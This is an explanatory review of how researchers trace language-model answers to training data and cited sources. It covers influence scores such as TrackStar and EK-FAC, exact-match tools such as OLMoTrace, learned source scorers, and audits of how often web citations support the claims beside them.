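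To measure influence, they introduced the tail-patch score, which is how much the probability of the answer rises after the finished model is trained for one more step on a top-ranked passage. They averaged the score over the top ten passages for each fact.

The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, without using the model. Gecko searches by meaning.

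| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages did more to make the model give the answer. The same thing happened in a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where the dataset marks which sentences state each fact. Training on the marked sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, while training on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90%. Chang and colleagues note that Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 for facts taught by fine-tuning.

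Two examples show how both results can be true. One query asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. TrackStar's top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Another query asked which language "Présent" is in, and the model wrongly answered English. A highly ranked passage repeated the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times, and text like this makes "English" a more likely answer to any question about a language. About 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name, whether or not they stated the fact.

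Some passages were irrelevant. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top result was an announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

The tail-patch score also measures something slightly different from what a user would want to know. It shows how one more reading of a passage would change a fully trained model. A page that taught the model a fact early in training may get a low score despite its importance, because the model has little left to learn from it. The score also favors gradient methods over keyword search, because it measures a rise in probability, which is close to what those methods are designed to predict. Gradient methods can still score poorly, however. When Chang and colleagues left out the unit normalization and the curvature correction, their gradient method scored only +0.04%, because it mostly retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

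In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) checked a version of the tail-patch score against full retraining. They removed the top-ranked passages for four generated sentences and retrained small models without them. Their own method, which did best overall on their tail-patch score, also picked the passages whose removal did the most damage. The test covered only four sentences, but the result suggests that the tail-patch score, which takes less compute, is a reasonable stand-in for retraining.

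On Berdoz and colleagues' Wikipedia model, however, TrackStar did far worse than BM25, a keyword search. With ten passages per query, the tail-patch scores were 57.0% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random passages. Berdoz and colleagues were explaining whole sentences that the model had written, and they ran TrackStar without its task-specific correction. Their score also counts both rises and falls in probability, measured relative to the starting probability. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses another version, which trains on 128 passages at once and records the change in the logarithm of the probability. Tail-patch scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when they use the same unit.

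### Removing a property and looking for it

The 2024 experiment left open whether the passages that stated the fact had taught it to the model. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this in November 2026 with a controlled test in three steps:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed the training sentences that contained it.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those questions, the removed sentences had made the difference.
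3. They used influence methods on the first model and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the property.

The methods were gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC). Each question came with a wrong alternative, and sentences were ranked by the difference between their influence on the right version and on the wrong one. The table gives the best result from any of the three methods with the largest models.

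| Property | Right and wrong versions | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are *few* cars / There are *all* cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm *not* playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt *himself* / The boy hurt *herself* | 30% |
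| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in *France* / Paris is in *Germany* | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | As above | 26% |

The figures for facts come from a lenient test, which counted a sentence as containing the fact if it mentioned both entities, whatever it said about them. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both, while 66% mentioned just one. For the capital of France, a sentence in the second group might mention Paris but not France. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten sentences, and most of these also mentioned just one entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to unit normalization, which gives a name more weight when the sentence contains little else.

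Keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time and matched the best influence method on question word order. It did worse on the rest, including facts, but the design put it at a disadvantage there. The ranking used the difference between a right and a wrong version, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", which left only the country names to search for. When the ranking used the right version alone, keyword search did substantially better on facts.

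For two of the grammatical patterns, reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, the influence methods did need the wrong version to work well. A chatbot explaining its own answer would have no wrong version to use and no indication of whether its answer was the right version.

The facts were also hard to remove. Filtering lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with enough coverage in its training data from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 261 facts were known to the full model but not to the filtered one, and the other model had 52. The models were small GPT-2 types trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion word fragments, with one random seed, and the influence methods searched a sample of about five million sentences. The percentages may well differ for a current chatbot. The design is still the best of those described here for testing a source display, because it first establishes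 which text the model learned from and then tests whether the method can find it.

### Hidden influence or a faulty measurement

If most of the top-ranked text doesn't state the fact or contain the pattern, it may have influenced the model indirectly, or the method may have ranked it wrongly. Two studies from October 2026 give evidence for each explanation.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used EK-FAC to rank about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell more than when they removed the sentences keyword search ranked highest.

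For the five patterns with enough examples to compare, these indirect sentences mattered more than a random 60,000 sentences containing the pattern. Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 on other patterns. The sentences tended to share some of the pattern's structure without containing all of it, much as "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". So, at least for grammar, an influence method can be right about text that looks like poor evidence. But Dai and colleagues tested groups of 60,000 sentences, so their results are little help in judging whether the ten sentences at the top of a list are the right ten.

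*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows the opposite problem. Its experiments taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. A good method should rank those documents at the top. TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Most other gradient methods did badly throughout, while BM25 did well.

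One cause was that the standard score averages over all the words in a document, though only a few of them state the fact. The other was the loss function. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss on that word contains a factor of (1 − *p*). Once the model has learned a fact well enough to give the crucial word a 99% probability, this factor shrinks the word's gradient a hundredfold. The score then depends mostly on words the model still predicts poorly, which may have nothing to do with the fact.

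The remedy was to switch to the negative log-odds loss, −log[p/(1 − p)], which lacks this factor, and to count only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one test with a simple gradient method and 50 documents per fact, the share of correct documents at the top was 1% originally, 30% with the top-ten-word limit alone, 35% with the new loss alone, and 100% with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised this share by 35 (for TrackStar) to 72 percentage points.

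The changes also helped on a different benchmark, which checked the scores by retraining. Removing the documents ranked highest by EK-FAC lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by 30%, compared with 46% for those ranked highest by the new scoring. Better scoring therefore improved results on both readable evidence and retraining, which suggests that some of the gap in the 2024 results was error. How much is unclear, because these tests used fine-tuning and invented facts with single-word answers that the model could not have guessed from other knowledge. A model answering a question about a real city can draw on a lot of loosely related text, and changing the loss should not remove that influence.

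Someone looking at a list of influential pages cannot easily tell an indirect influence from a mistake. For example, the biography that helped the model guess "Addis Ababa" and the podcast announcement that came up for Cadillac both look irrelevant.

### Answers that no page contains

For some questions, readers should not expect the top-ranked text to state the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the documents for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

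For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions, but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The sample did contain relevant documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A search found documents with the result of an intermediate step, but EK-FAC had not ranked them in the top 500.

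Text showing how to do the calculation did rank highly. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that gave the formula or implemented it in code, such as a short JavaScript function for the equation of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

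Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure rather than looking up results. They acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents missing from the sample. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and it would be odd for the formula to rank so highly if the models were not using it. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which may have taught the models how to set out their reasoning.

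A list of sources for such an answer could still be useful. A reader can use a page with the slope formula to check the calculation, even though the page doesn't contain the answer.

### Whether the methods agree with each other

Two methods could each be somewhat accurate and still produce very different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal signals, separate text-embedding models (which search by meaning, as Gecko does), or shared words. For each test question, every method ranked the same 1,000 documents.

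Methods of the same type agreed moderately well in their overall rankings, and the two embedding models agreed most closely. Methods of different types mostly did not agree, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. These patterns were similar across models and tasks.

In an easier test, Schoenegger and Roth checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only between methods of the same type. Between types, only pairings of word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 65%. Gradient similarity and influence functions with a curvature correction did well on this test, even though their overall rankings barely correlated.

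That last result may be less reassuring than it seems. The test fits a new weight for every question, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would get a perfect score. A user comparing their lists of sources would see opposite rankings.

Reading the documents explained some of the differences. Keyword methods often picked up repeated phrases in the instructions, while gradient and embedding methods grouped questions that called for a similar kind of response. One group mixed refusals of unsafe requests with questions about when the model's training data ends. The choice of method can therefore determine which documents appear as sources, but the study didn't retrain any models, so it can't show which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, which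 is a concern if money or blame depends on the result.

### Whether the gap closes as models grow

Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact as the models got larger and trained for longer. They suggest that more capable models learn facts more from text that states them and rely less on loose associations. If so, the passages that influence an answer and the passages that support it might largely be the same in a model much bigger than theirs.

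This makes some sense, because a model that has learned little about Alemayehu Shumye has to infer the answer from his name, while a better one may draw on his biography. But part of the trend could have a simpler explanation. A method has a better chance of finding where a model learned a fact if the model has learned it, and the models' accuracy on the full set of facts rose from 16.3% to 32.4% with size. The test traced the correct answer even when the model would have given a wrong one.

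Other results, however, suggest that the link between influential text and the answer is harder to see in models that are larger or trained on more text. Grosse and colleagues found that the influential text was more abstractly related to the answer in larger models. In the controlled study by Sindlinger and colleagues, the most influential sentences contained reflexive pronouns significantly more often for models trained on less text. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to factual questions in the most influential documents less often for their larger model, although they attributed this to the more obscure questions they used for that model.

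Shrinking gradients are a further obstacle, because the standard loss gives less weight to the words that state a fact as the model becomes more certain of it. Chang and colleagues saw signs of this. Close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact when it appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the training text, but the share dropped for facts that appeared more than 10,000 times. They suggest that the model had learned those facts early and that some of the questions were badly formed. Better scoring may remove this obstacle, but researchers have not yet shown that it does for facts learned in pretraining.

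Chang and colleagues point out that even in the 8-billion-parameter model, sentences that stated the fact moved the answer less than TrackStar's choices did. The idea of convergence also applies only to facts that a page can state. When a larger model calculates the slope in a new problem, there still won't be a page that contains the answer.

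## Matching an answer's words to the training corpus

Influence methods work from a model's gradients, and the passages they rank highly often look unrelated to the answer. A simpler approach is to search the training text for the answer's own words, without analyzing the model. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organization, added a tool that does this, OLMoTrace, to its public chat site, the Ai2 Playground. After an Ai2 model answers a question, the user can press a button to highlight phrases in the answer and list training documents that contain those exact phrases.

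*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the OLMoTrace tool as the first system to trace answers to a model's full training data in real time. For the largest model covered at launch, that data comprised 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), including the fine-tuning data. According to The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, the tool began with three models, the 32B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 Instruct and the smaller OLMoE. Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3 in November 2025. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (July 2026) still described it as linking the output of the "fully open Olmo models" to matching training text.

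### How the search works

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long. OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine that Liu and other researchers introduced in 2024, which sorts the text in advance. It sorts suffixes, a suffix being everything from a given position to the end of the text. Suppose the whole corpus is the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". It has six suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are:

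| Row | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat sat on the mat | 2 |
| 2 | mat | 6 |
| 3 | on the mat | 4 |
| 4 | sat on the mat | 3 |
| 5 | the cat sat on the mat | 1 |
| 6 | the mat | 5 |

The last column is the suffix array. The computer stores only these positions and looks up the words in the text itself. The positions where a phrase occurs are next to each other in the array, as in rows 5 and 6 for "the", so finding the first and last shows how often the phrase occurs and where. The search repeatedly halves the list, much as a person looks up a word in a paper dictionary. For a corpus of this size, about 40 halvings are enough.

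Now suppose a model writes "a dog sat on the cat". For each word, OLMoTrace looks for the longest phrase starting there that appears in the corpus. The phrase "sat on the cat" isn't in the corpus, but it would fall between rows 3 and 4 in alphabetical order. The suffix that shares the most opening words with it must be in one of those two rows. Row 3 shares none and row 4 shares "sat on the", so that is the longest match. OLMoTrace can find it with a single lookup instead of trying shorter and shorter phrases.

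The longest match starting at "on" is "on the", which the program discards because it lies inside "sat on the". The longest match starting at the next word is "the cat", while "a" and "dog" match nothing. That leaves two maximal matching spans, "sat on the" and "the cat". In real answers, a span also cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end partway through a word.

### From matches to highlights

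A long answer can contain far more spans than anyone would want to read. OLMoTrace keeps one for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an answer of average length in the tests by Liu and colleagues. It multiplies the frequencies of each span's tokens in the training data and keeps the spans with the lowest products. Four words that each make up a twentieth of the text have a product of 1 in 160,000. A single word that occurs once in a million words has a lower product, so a short phrase containing an unusual name can be chosen over a longer run of common words. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest spans instead, a relevant document came first for 57% of answers, compared with 64% when they kept the spans with the lowest products.

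For each span, the program fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if more than ten contain it. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight. In the toy example, the merged highlight would be "sat on the cat", which appears nowhere in the corpus. Other merged highlights should not appear there either, because the first step would have found the whole phrase as a single span if it had. A long highlight may therefore combine phrases from different documents. Users can check by clicking a document to see which words it contains. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses a rebuilt version of the procedure that merges spans only if the combined phrase also occurs in the corpus.

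Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the answer as the search query. Brighter colors mark the documents and phrases with higher scores. The process takes a few seconds and doesn't use the model's weights, so the highlights would be the same if a person had typed the answer.

### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues checked the results on 98 conversations between Ai2 staff and OLMo models. A human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a document would get 0 if it was about heart attacks, 1 if it was about cancer in general, 2 if it was about a side effect of breast cancer treatment, and 3 if it was about a symptom of breast cancer.

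The expert gave an early version of the tool an average score of 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the same documents slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and its scores correlated with the expert's at 0.73. Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to guide improvements. GPT-4o gave the final version an average of 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. It rated 63% of first documents and 55% of top-five documents at least 2.

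So more than a third of the top-ranked documents were off topic or only broadly related. The scale also measures only topic, so a page about breast cancer symptoms that contradicted the answer could still get a 3.

The paper's examples show where the tool is most useful. In one, OLMo writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the highlight leads to documents containing those words. The user can read the surrounding text, find the address of the original web page and judge whether to believe it. In another, OLMo writes a Tolkien-style story, and the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matches fan fiction about hobbits. A reader who thought the model had invented the line would learn that someone had written it before.

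In a third example, a model solving a competition mathematics problem writes a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line appears in its fine-tuning data. The model may not have copied it. Standard notation leaves few ways to write that calculation, so a model that had learned the general method would probably produce the same line. The experiments by Ruis and colleagues suggest that models do learn such methods.

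### What a match proves

A match proves that the words were in the training data, which is more than an influence score can establish, because the score is an estimate. But Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

Other descriptions of the tool were bolder. At the launch, Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, told The AI Economy that it showed "what is the source of that model's response". The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reported that users could determine whether a response came from memorized knowledge, creative combination or pure hallucination. Jiacheng Liu, who led the research, described the tool accurately in the same set of launch interviews: "We're just showing you some associations".

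Whether a match is a sign of influence depends largely on its length and rarity. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, it almost certainly learned the passage from some copy of it. Memorization researchers usually count a copied passage only if it is at least 50 tokens long, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find*. Most matches are much shorter. Barmina and colleagues gave three open models ordinary sentences to continue, then searched the models' training data for text matching the continuations. The longest match in each continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens. At most 3 in 10,000 continuations were complete copies of 50 tokens or more.

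These models had no chat training, so the figures for a chatbot may differ. Still, a match of a dozen or so common words is weak evidence that a document shaped the answer, since a model that had never read the document could easily write the same phrase. When The AI Economy's reporter asked about Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary, one highlighted phrase linked to a document about the Soviet Union.

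Liu and colleagues assume that training text sharing words with an answer is likely to have influenced it. The TrackStar experiments partly support this, because training on passages found by keyword search made the answer more probable. But that is evidence about keyword search in general. Liu and colleagues did not retrain a model without the matched documents, so their own results are about relevance rather than influence.

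Duplicated text makes it harder to say which document was responsible. Barmina and colleagues tested their version of the tool on 360 passages taken from known training documents. It found the exact text every time and the original document 357 times. In the other three cases, more than ten documents contained the passage, and the original was not among those retrieved. If a phrase occurs in a thousand documents, ten chosen at random have a 1% chance of including any particular one.

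The most heavily copied text is often the least interesting. In three of four tests by Barmina and colleagues, the models reproduced about as much training text with no prompt as they did when given the opening of a training document, or more. Most of it was software licenses, code and templates.

### Why a match does not make a statement true

Even the toy example includes a false statement built from wording found in the corpus. In the corpus, the cat sat on the mat. The model writes that a dog sat on the cat, and every word after "a dog" can be highlighted.

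*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the newly released Olmo 3 32B Think model wrote a conference biography of the programmer Simon Willison. The biography included false claims that Willison had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace highlighted stock phrases, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a document about someone else. None of the documents it listed had anything to do with Willison.

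In that case, a reader who opened the documents would at least see that they were irrelevant. A falsehood that many people have repeated is more dangerous. Suppose a model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The corpus may hold thousands of pages containing that claim, and the highlight would look just like the one for the Space Needle. The number of matches measures how often people have written something, not whether it is true. Some of the matching pages may even correct the mistake, since "It is a myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" contains the same words, but a reader would have to read the rest of the page to notice.

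### Wording the search misses

A phrase with no highlight may still have appeared in the model's training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses infini-gram to count how often sentences from books occur in training data and treats each count as a minimum. If a website reprints a sentence with different punctuation, a curly quotation mark or a moved line break, the tokens change and the search misses it. The search also misses pages that give the same fact in other words.

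Small changes by the model have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues found that counting near-exact copies as well as exact ones reveals significantly more memorized text. If a model reproduced a memorized page but changed a word in every line, OLMoTrace could match only short fragments.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with a rival method on computer code in which the names of variables and functions had changed. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, since snippets that short rarely include a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each changed name broke the match, leaving short pieces that many other programs also contained.

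Barmina and colleagues mention a looser search tool from 2026, SoftMatcha 2, which allows for replaced, added or missing words. Looser matches give less certainty than exact ones, because a similar phrase may have an independent origin.

### Finding the source of a reworded answer

When an answer rewords its source, a method has to compare meanings to find that source. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how well this works on facts whose source they controlled. They had language models write encyclopedia articles about invented people, places, organizations and events. They then removed near-duplicates and articles whose titles seemed to refer to something real, which left 3,537. They further trained nine open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and variants of them. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and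 had various methods search for the article behind each response.

Each article had paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and an "anti-document", which did not. An anti-document shares the article's subject, style and much of its wording, but omits or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. Suppose an article describes an invented lighthouse whose first keeper was Orla Venn. The anti-document would describe the same lighthouse but omit the keeper's name or give a different one. A search by topic would barely distinguish the two, though only the article supports the answer "Orla Venn". A user shown a list of sources could likewise mistake a page on the right subject for a real source if they didn't check it for the fact.

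Li and colleagues also disguised the questions. They measured success by Recall@10, the percentage of responses for which at least one correct version of the source appears anywhere among the ten highest-ranked documents. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| How the question reaches the model | Best of eleven text searches | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
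| Unrelated words replace many of its key words, with a key to decode them | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The text searches were easy to mislead. On Qwen3-8B, one of the larger models, a search using both the question and the response found the source of 43.1% of responses to direct questions, but only 16.6% when substitute words disguised the questions. Using the response alone, the same search program found the source for 43.0% of the disguised questions, so the misleading words had evidently led it to the wrong documents.

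The trained scorer is a small neural network that turns a response *r* and a document *D* into lists of numbers and gives the pair a score *s*(*r*, *D*) for how closely they match. During training it sees a response with its true source, D⁺, and a set of wrong documents, N. It adjusts itself to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [ exp s(r, D⁺) / ( exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D) ) ], with the sum running over every D in N

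The loss is close to zero only when the true source scores well above all the wrong documents, which include unrelated articles, similar articles found by a text search, and anti-documents. Because of the anti-documents, the scorer can't succeed by recognizing the topic and has to learn which details matter. Li and colleagues trained the scorer on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. It beat the best of eleven text searches in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. This is a demanding comparison, because they picked the best search separately for each combination.

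For some models, the scorer also used the model's internal signals, which helped most when substitute words disguised the question. In that case, a scorer using internal signals alone found more than three times as many sources as one using text alone. A model's internal representation of an answer therefore seems to retain some information about the source even when the wording has changed.

An average of 52.2 still means that about 48 responses in 100 would come with ten documents that don't include the source. The figure is about 23 in 100 for direct questions and about 82 for indirect ones. Nothing on the screen would distinguish these lists from the successful ones, and many of the wrong documents would be about the right subject. Even when a list includes the source, the user still has to work out which document contains the fact, and where. Li and colleagues say that future systems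 should report how reliable their results are and point to particular sentences.

Performance on a real corpus could be much worse. Every question in the test had a source among a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas OLMoTrace searches billions of documents, and a real answer may have thousands of sources or none. The scorer was also trained on responses with known sources, and such examples would be hard to obtain for ordinary web text. MinHash, the only word-matching method among the eleven searches, found fewer than 1% of sources, but this is weak evidence of how OLMoTrace would perform. MinHash compares the overall vocabulary of two texts, which is a poor way to match a short answer with a long article.

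The scorer ranks pages by how well they support an answer, and Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim". In this experiment support and influence largely coincide, because the models could hardly have produced the invented facts without being trained on text that contained them. For a fact about the real world, the scorer could find a page that strongly supports the answer but that the model never needed to produce it.

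### Models whose training text is secret

Corpus matching requires a complete copy of the training text. Most developers of open-weight models release the weights but not the data, so OLMoTrace cannot cover their models or ChatGPT. A few fully open model families are exceptions. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus in addition to Olmo.

A company with a closed model could build the same display from its private data, but users would have to trust the company's claim that the index was complete. Liu told The AI Economy that such companies may hesitate because the display would expose what they trained on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like theirs can make copyrighted text and personal information in the training data easier to find.

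Outsiders can search public collections of text that a closed model may have learned from. In 2026 readers accused a writer of using AI to write a prize-winning short story. Xinyue Liu, a student of Tuhin Chakrabarty at Stony Brook University, ran the story through infini-gram and found that its phrase "sour tang of fermenting" echoed a line on a fan-fiction website. Chakrabarty calls such matches "circumstantial evidence" that supports an AI-writing detector's result, and Ai2 notes that they don't prove where a phrase originated.

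In a larger study, Chakrabarty's group looked for expressions that occur in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's snapshot of the web. Such expressions covered 41.6% of the text in top-selling self-published books with a lot of detected AI text, and 37.2% in comparable books with none. The difference may reflect how AI writes, but readers can infer little from a shared rare phrase alone, since such phrases were nearly as common in books apparently written without AI.

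Researchers can also question a model to test whether it has seen a text. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, gave models a paragraph from a book along with three altered versions and asked which was the original. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so a model that does much better has probably seen the book. If the weights are public, researchers can also give the model the start of a passage and measure how likely it is to continue word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, did this for 200 books and found that the amount memorized varied widely, up to an entire book in extreme cases.

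These tests can show that a model learned from a book, which may be enough for a copyright dispute, but they can't identify which document shaped a particular answer. Searching public text can't either, because a closed model may never have been trained on the matching page, and the page it did learn from may be in a private archive that outsiders can't search.

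## How often cited web pages support the claims beside them

Anyone can check a citation to a web page by opening the page, so researchers can audit commercial products without access to the model or its training data. In three 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results), the cited pages supported 47%, 67% and 89% of the claims. Much of this spread comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as support.

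### From a question to a numbered link

Models differ greatly in how often they search the web before answering. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. An answer written without a search may have no links. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, gpt-5.4-mini searched in only half of its 380 requests, and none of the answers it wrote without searching had a citation.

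If the model does search, it writes short queries such as "moon diameter km" and sends them to a search engine. In conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT sent about three queries per prompt, received about 43 links, and cited four on average.

The search engine usually returns a short extract from each page. The model can open the full page, but often doesn't. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited in research reports, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from extracts with a median length of 585 characters.

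The program then puts the retrieved text into the model's prompt and gives each source an identifier. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which documents models choose to cite, used a prompt meant to resemble those of commercial products. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from the sources provided and to put a source identifier after every factual sentence. For example, the model might write that the moon is 3,475 kilometers across and then add a source's identifier, which the software turns into a link.

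The model predicts that identifier as it predicts every other word, so this basic design doesn't guarantee that the second source contains the figure. Some developers offer more precise citations. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, records which characters of a document each reference points to (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, *Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). A reader still has to judge whether that passage supports the sentence.

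Deep research agents, which write long reports, repeat this cycle many times. In some, one model reads pages and writes notes, and another turns the notes into a report. This creates more places for a citation to go wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) lists, among other errors, a citation that appears in the notes but is missing from the final sentence.

In other systems, the model writes the answer first, and a second search then looks for pages to cite that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations can't show how the model arrived at its answer, even if it read other documents before writing. A citation written along with the answer might show this, but the model may instead have answered from memory and then picked a suitable page (post-rationalization). A reader who only wants to check the moon's diameter needs citation correctness, meaning that the cited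 page supports the claim beside it.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually summarize citation correctness with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support from their citations. Suppose a chatbot gives this four-sentence answer about the moon:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
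|---|---|---|
| The moon is about 3,475 kilometers across. | A, B | Both give the figure. |
| That is a little over a quarter of Earth's diameter. | A, C | A gives both diameters. C covers only the moon's phases. |
| The moon moves about 3.8 centimeters farther away each year. | D | D states that the moon is moving away, but not how fast. |
| Astronauts left mirrors there that make this measurable. | None | |

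Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60%. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. If partial support were enough, page D would count, raising precision to 80% and recall to 75%.

Precision and recall can also move in opposite directions. If the chatbot kept only its citation to page B, precision would be 100% and recall 25%. Many audits report a third number, the share of cited sentences that have support, here two out of three, or 67%. This measure leaves out the uncited sentence about the mirrors, so a system can improve its score by not citing its weakest claims.

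None of these numbers measures whether the citations are in useful places. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer cites three documents for the title, which was already in the question, and none for the duration it gives, "three months".

### How people and models judge support

The most direct way to judge whether a page supports a claim is to have a person read both. People agree closely on simple labels but less on fine distinctions. In a study by Singha Roy and colleagues, two annotators used a five-point scale to rate how far 73 claims overstated their evidence. The two gave the same score 58% of the time.

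Large audits use software instead. An entailment model estimates whether a statement follows from a passage. Some researchers give the same task to a general language model. In either case, researchers may first need to split the answer into separate claims and rewrite each one so it makes sense alone. For example, "That is a little over a quarter of Earth's diameter" can't be checked until someone replaces "that" with "the moon's diameter".

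Automated checks can be too strict. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used an entailment model called HallOumi to check statements in AI Overviews against the pages they cited. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported, while HallOumi classified 54 as supported. Correcting for this difference raised the estimated share of supported statements in the whole audit from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%.

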